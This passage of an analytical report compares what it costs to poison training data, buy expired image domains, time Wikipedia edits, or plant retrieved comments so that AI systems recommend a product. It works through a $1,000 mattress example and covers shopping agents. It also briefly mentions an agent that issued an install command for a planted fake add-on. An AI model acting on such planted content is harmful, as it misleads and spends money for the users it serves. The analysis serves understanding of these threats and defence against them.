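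People who choose a chatbot for news may check more. Among the Reuters Institute's respondents, 9% use AI for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from AI to the original story, which is almost half of those users. For search engines, 19% of respondents say the same. AI news users are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the story. These habits are self-reported, and people who use AI for news tend to be unusually interested in news.

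### The routes side by side

The table marks each entry as measured (M), inferred (I) or unknown (U). Measured entries include simulations and sellers' listed prices.

| | Planted documents | Expired domains | Wiki edits | Retrieved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit | $5 per comment that passes a developer's filters (I) | From 0.15 cents per picture a year (M) | No known price for a covert edit (U) | $0.20 per comment, before removals (M) |
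| Items needed | 250 for a simple backdoor (M) | 1,000 pictures per label (M) | About 15 edits for each one that enters a snapshot (I) | One comment of 13 words (M) |
| Delay | Months, until a new model (I) | Until a developer downloads the list and trains a model (I) | Up to a month for the snapshot, then months for a model (I) | Hours to five days (M) |
| Duration | As long as people use the model (I) | As long as people use the model (I) | As long as people use the model (I) | At least four days after deletion, on one service (M) |
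| Upkeep | None (I) | Yearly renewal of the domain (M) | None once in the snapshot (I) | $522 a quarter per keyword (M) |
| Reach | All users of a model, for one claim or trigger (I) | Image models, for one label (M) | All developers who use the snapshot, for one article (I) | Several systems, unevenly, for one topic (M) |
| Detection | Hard (I) | Easy with hashes, which also reject good pictures (M) | Often quick for obvious vandalism, unknown for subtle edits (U) | Hard for cheap automatic checks (M) |
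| Use in the wild | Attempts, with no proven effect on a model (U) | None found in a 2022 search (M) | Covert edits alleged, timed edits unknown (U) | Yes (M) |

The $5 cost of a planted document is based on the 20-cent price of a Reddit comment and the simulation in which 4% of comments got through a developer's filters. At that rate, an attacker would need about 25 comments for each one that survived. Comments on smaller sites may cost less, but the developer may never crawl those pages.

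Every entry for retrieved content comes from a measurement, but only one entry for planted documents does. An attacker can check the effect of a comment within days, while someone who plants training data has to wait for a new model to come out. Even then, they can't easily tell whether the planted text caused the model's answer. This uncertainty adds to the attacker's costs, because they may keep paying for something that never had any effect.

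### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a little-known mattress company has $1,000 and wants AI systems to recommend it. During its campaign, people ask these systems 10,000 questions about which mattress to buy.

On the retrieval route, a comment that survives moderation costs $20, as in the earlier example, so three comments on the threads that come up most often would cost $60. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for three altered pages in Co-STORM, the company's name would appear in about 4,090 of the 10,000 answers. Spending the other $940 on the same topic would add little, since altering every page from a subreddit worked no better than altering three.

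A company with 50 products could instead place one comment on each of 50 topics. If people asked 10,000 questions on every topic, about 150,000 answers would name one of its products, for less than a cent each. At the 10% success rate of the more realistic supplement test, the total would be 50,000 answers at two cents each. A better estimate would need the real number of questions, which the AI companies know but the attacker doesn't. Both estimates also rely on success rates from open research systems running an old model. If the company hired a Chinese GEO firm instead, $1,000 would pay for slightly less than two quarters of service for one keyword, with no reliable success rate.

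The same $1,000 would pay for 5,000 comments aimed at training data, and about 200 of them would get through the filters. That is fewer than the 250 listed in the table for a backdoor, which would be no use to a mattress company anyway. The experiment that changed ordinary product preferences used roughly a million tokens per preference. If each comment has 100 tokens, 200 comments have 20,000, or 2% of that amount, and commercial models train on far more text than the model in the experiment. Nobody seems to have measured how many documents it takes to change an everyday recommendation in a full-sized model.

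Expired domains give the company control of pictures in the dataset. For up to $100, it could substitute its own logo for 1,000 pictures with captions about luxury bedding. An image model trained on the altered copy might then match the logo to luxury bedding, since the equivalent attack worked for six of ten labels. The full $1,000 would cover ten labels. No experiment shows that this would change any answer about which mattress to buy. Even for image models, no one knows how many downloads of the dataset lead to a product that anyone uses.

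Wikipedia edits have no suitable market price, so this estimate uses the cost of labour. At ten minutes per edit and $20 an hour, $1,000 pays for 300 edits. If each has a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot, about 20 would. There aren't 300 articles where a mattress brand could plausibly belong, so the company would do better to edit one article just before each monthly snapshot. At the same rate, it would have a 55% chance of getting at least one edit into a snapshot within a year, for about $40 of labour. This assumes that Wikipedia's editors don't block the account or protect the article after the first few attempts, though they probably would. A successful edit would add one sentence to a very large corpus, and its effect on the model's answers is unknown.

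Retrieved content is therefore the only route for which the company can estimate how many answers would change. For the other three, it can estimate only how much material it would place.

### How growth changes the order

Each row of the next table changes one condition and ranks the routes from the one that gains most, or loses least, to the one that gains least, or loses most. The rankings are inferences from the figures above.

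| Change | Best for the attacker | Second | Third | Worst for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many users | Retrieved content | Wiki edits | Planted documents | Expired domains |
| A corpus ten times larger | Retrieved content | Expired domains | Planted documents | Wiki edits |
| A hundred topics instead of one | Retrieved content | Wiki edits | Expired domains | Planted documents |
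| A year instead of a week | Planted documents | Expired domains | Wiki edits | Retrieved content |
| Many attackers instead of one | Planted documents | Expired domains | Wiki edits | Retrieved content |

If the number of AI users doubles, a comment that AI systems already fetch reaches the new users immediately, at no extra cost. A wiki edit reaches them immediately only if a chatbot fetches the live article before somebody undoes the edit. An effect already trained into a model would also reach them immediately, but an attacker who starts planting documents today has to wait for the next model. The expired-domain route reaches more people only if the new users use image models.

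Most adults in the United States already read AI summaries, so the number of readers there can't double. The number of questions AI answers can still double, because Google produced overviews for fewer than half of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment and only a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily. More questions on the same topics help an attacker as much as more readers would.

A training corpus ten times larger wouldn't affect retrieval, which doesn't depend on the size of the training data. The price of pictures hardly changes with size either, at least among the large lists. LAION-2B-en is more than five times the size of LAION-400M, and $1,000 buys about the same number of pictures from each. It is unknown whether 1,000 pictures would still be enough in the larger list. A backdoor seems to need the same number of planted documents in a corpus of any size, but a false claim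 about a well-covered subject may need ten times as many. Wikipedia wouldn't grow along with the corpus, so its share would shrink to about a tenth of what it is now.

**A hundred topics.** Here the costs are easiest to compare:

| Route | Cost per topic | Cost of 100 topics | What the attacker gets for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content | $20 | $2,000 | One comment that survives moderation |
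| Wiki edits | $51 | $5,100 | One altered article in a snapshot |
| Expired domains | $100 | $10,000 | 1,000 pictures |
| Planted documents | $1,250 | $125,000 | 250 documents that pass the filters |

Retrieved content is the cheapest route, but it still costs 100 times as much for 100 topics as for one, regardless of the number of users. Finding the topics would add to the totals for all four routes.

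Training would be cheaper only if the attacker wanted the same behaviour on every topic. A backdoor can work on any subject, and training on state media shifted one model's answers on Chinese politics. In principle, a single payment could affect every user of a model on many subjects. But the attacker can't choose which developer collects the documents, correct a mistake afterwards or be sure that the effect will survive later training. These limits make training of little use to a mattress company, though a government that wants a general slant over many years might accept them.

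In the first week, only retrieved content is likely to change any answers. The order in the table reflects the cost of the other 51 weeks. Planted documents cost nothing more if they stay online, and each new crawl gives them another chance to enter a corpus. The price of a domain already covers a year, although the buyer may also have to pay for a server. Eleven more wiki edits would cost about $37 in labour. A GEO firm would charge about $2,090 to keep one keyword in place for the year. Retrieved content also earns money throughout the year, so its high upkeep cost doesn't make it the least profitable route.

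**Many attackers.** Sellers who plant Reddit comments about mattresses compete for a few places in the same answer. When all nine invented brands in the skincare experiment made false claims, the benefit to each almost disappeared. Rivals on Wikipedia may undo each other's edits, which would attract experienced editors. Only one buyer can own an expired domain at a time, so competition would push prices up from a very low level. People who plant backdoors with different triggers have no obvious reason to interfere with each other, though apparently nobody has tested such backdoors together in one model. If they planted competing product recommendations instead, they would face much the same problem as the mattress sellers.

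Several of these changes happen together as AI use grows. A larger audience also attracts competitors, so retrieved content should keep its advantage longest on topics too small to interest them.

### Agents that buy without a person checking

So far, a changed answer has been worth something only if a reader acted on it. In the worked example, 1% of readers did. An agent that can place an order or install a program may act on a recommendation without showing it to anyone.

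Few people use agents this way yet. According to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Wahba reports that only 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction. Growth has been fast, though from a tiny base. In *Agentic BFCM* (2026), Forter counted 197 times as many orders by agents during Cyber Week as in the previous year's peak season. These orders averaged $218, compared with $98 when customers bought directly. Forter sells fraud prevention, and its figures cover only the merchants in its network.

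Agents could add substantially to an attacker's gain even if they handled only a small share of questions. Suppose they handled 1% of the 10,000 questions in the worked example and bought the planted product whenever it came up. The product's name would appear in 30.7% of answers, so agents would make about 31 purchases from 100 questions. That is as many as human readers would make from the other 9,900, and it would double the attacker's gain. Doubling is an upper limit, because an agent that finds several products may well choose another one.

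At a share of one in 6,150, agents would handle fewer than two of the 10,000 questions and add about $25 to a gain of $1,530. Their share would have to rise about 60-fold to reach 1%. Forter measured more growth than that in a year, but it started from almost nothing, so it is a poor guide to later growth.

Agents already make poor purchases when nobody is known to have planted anything. Visa told 22 of them to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents misunderstood what the customer wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether a television would work for games.

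There seems to be no documented case of an agent spending a customer's money because of a planted page. The closest experiment with planted content used invented add-ons for OpenClaw, and it involved software rather than shopping. In that experiment, GPT-5.4-mini only gave the command to install the fake add-on, so a person could still have decided not to run it.

Payment systems can limit the damage. OpenAI's Wallet, introduced in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. A $100 limit prevents an agent from buying a $2,000 mattress because of one Reddit comment. It does much less against a $50 product, which an attacker could sell to many customers without exceeding anyone's limit.
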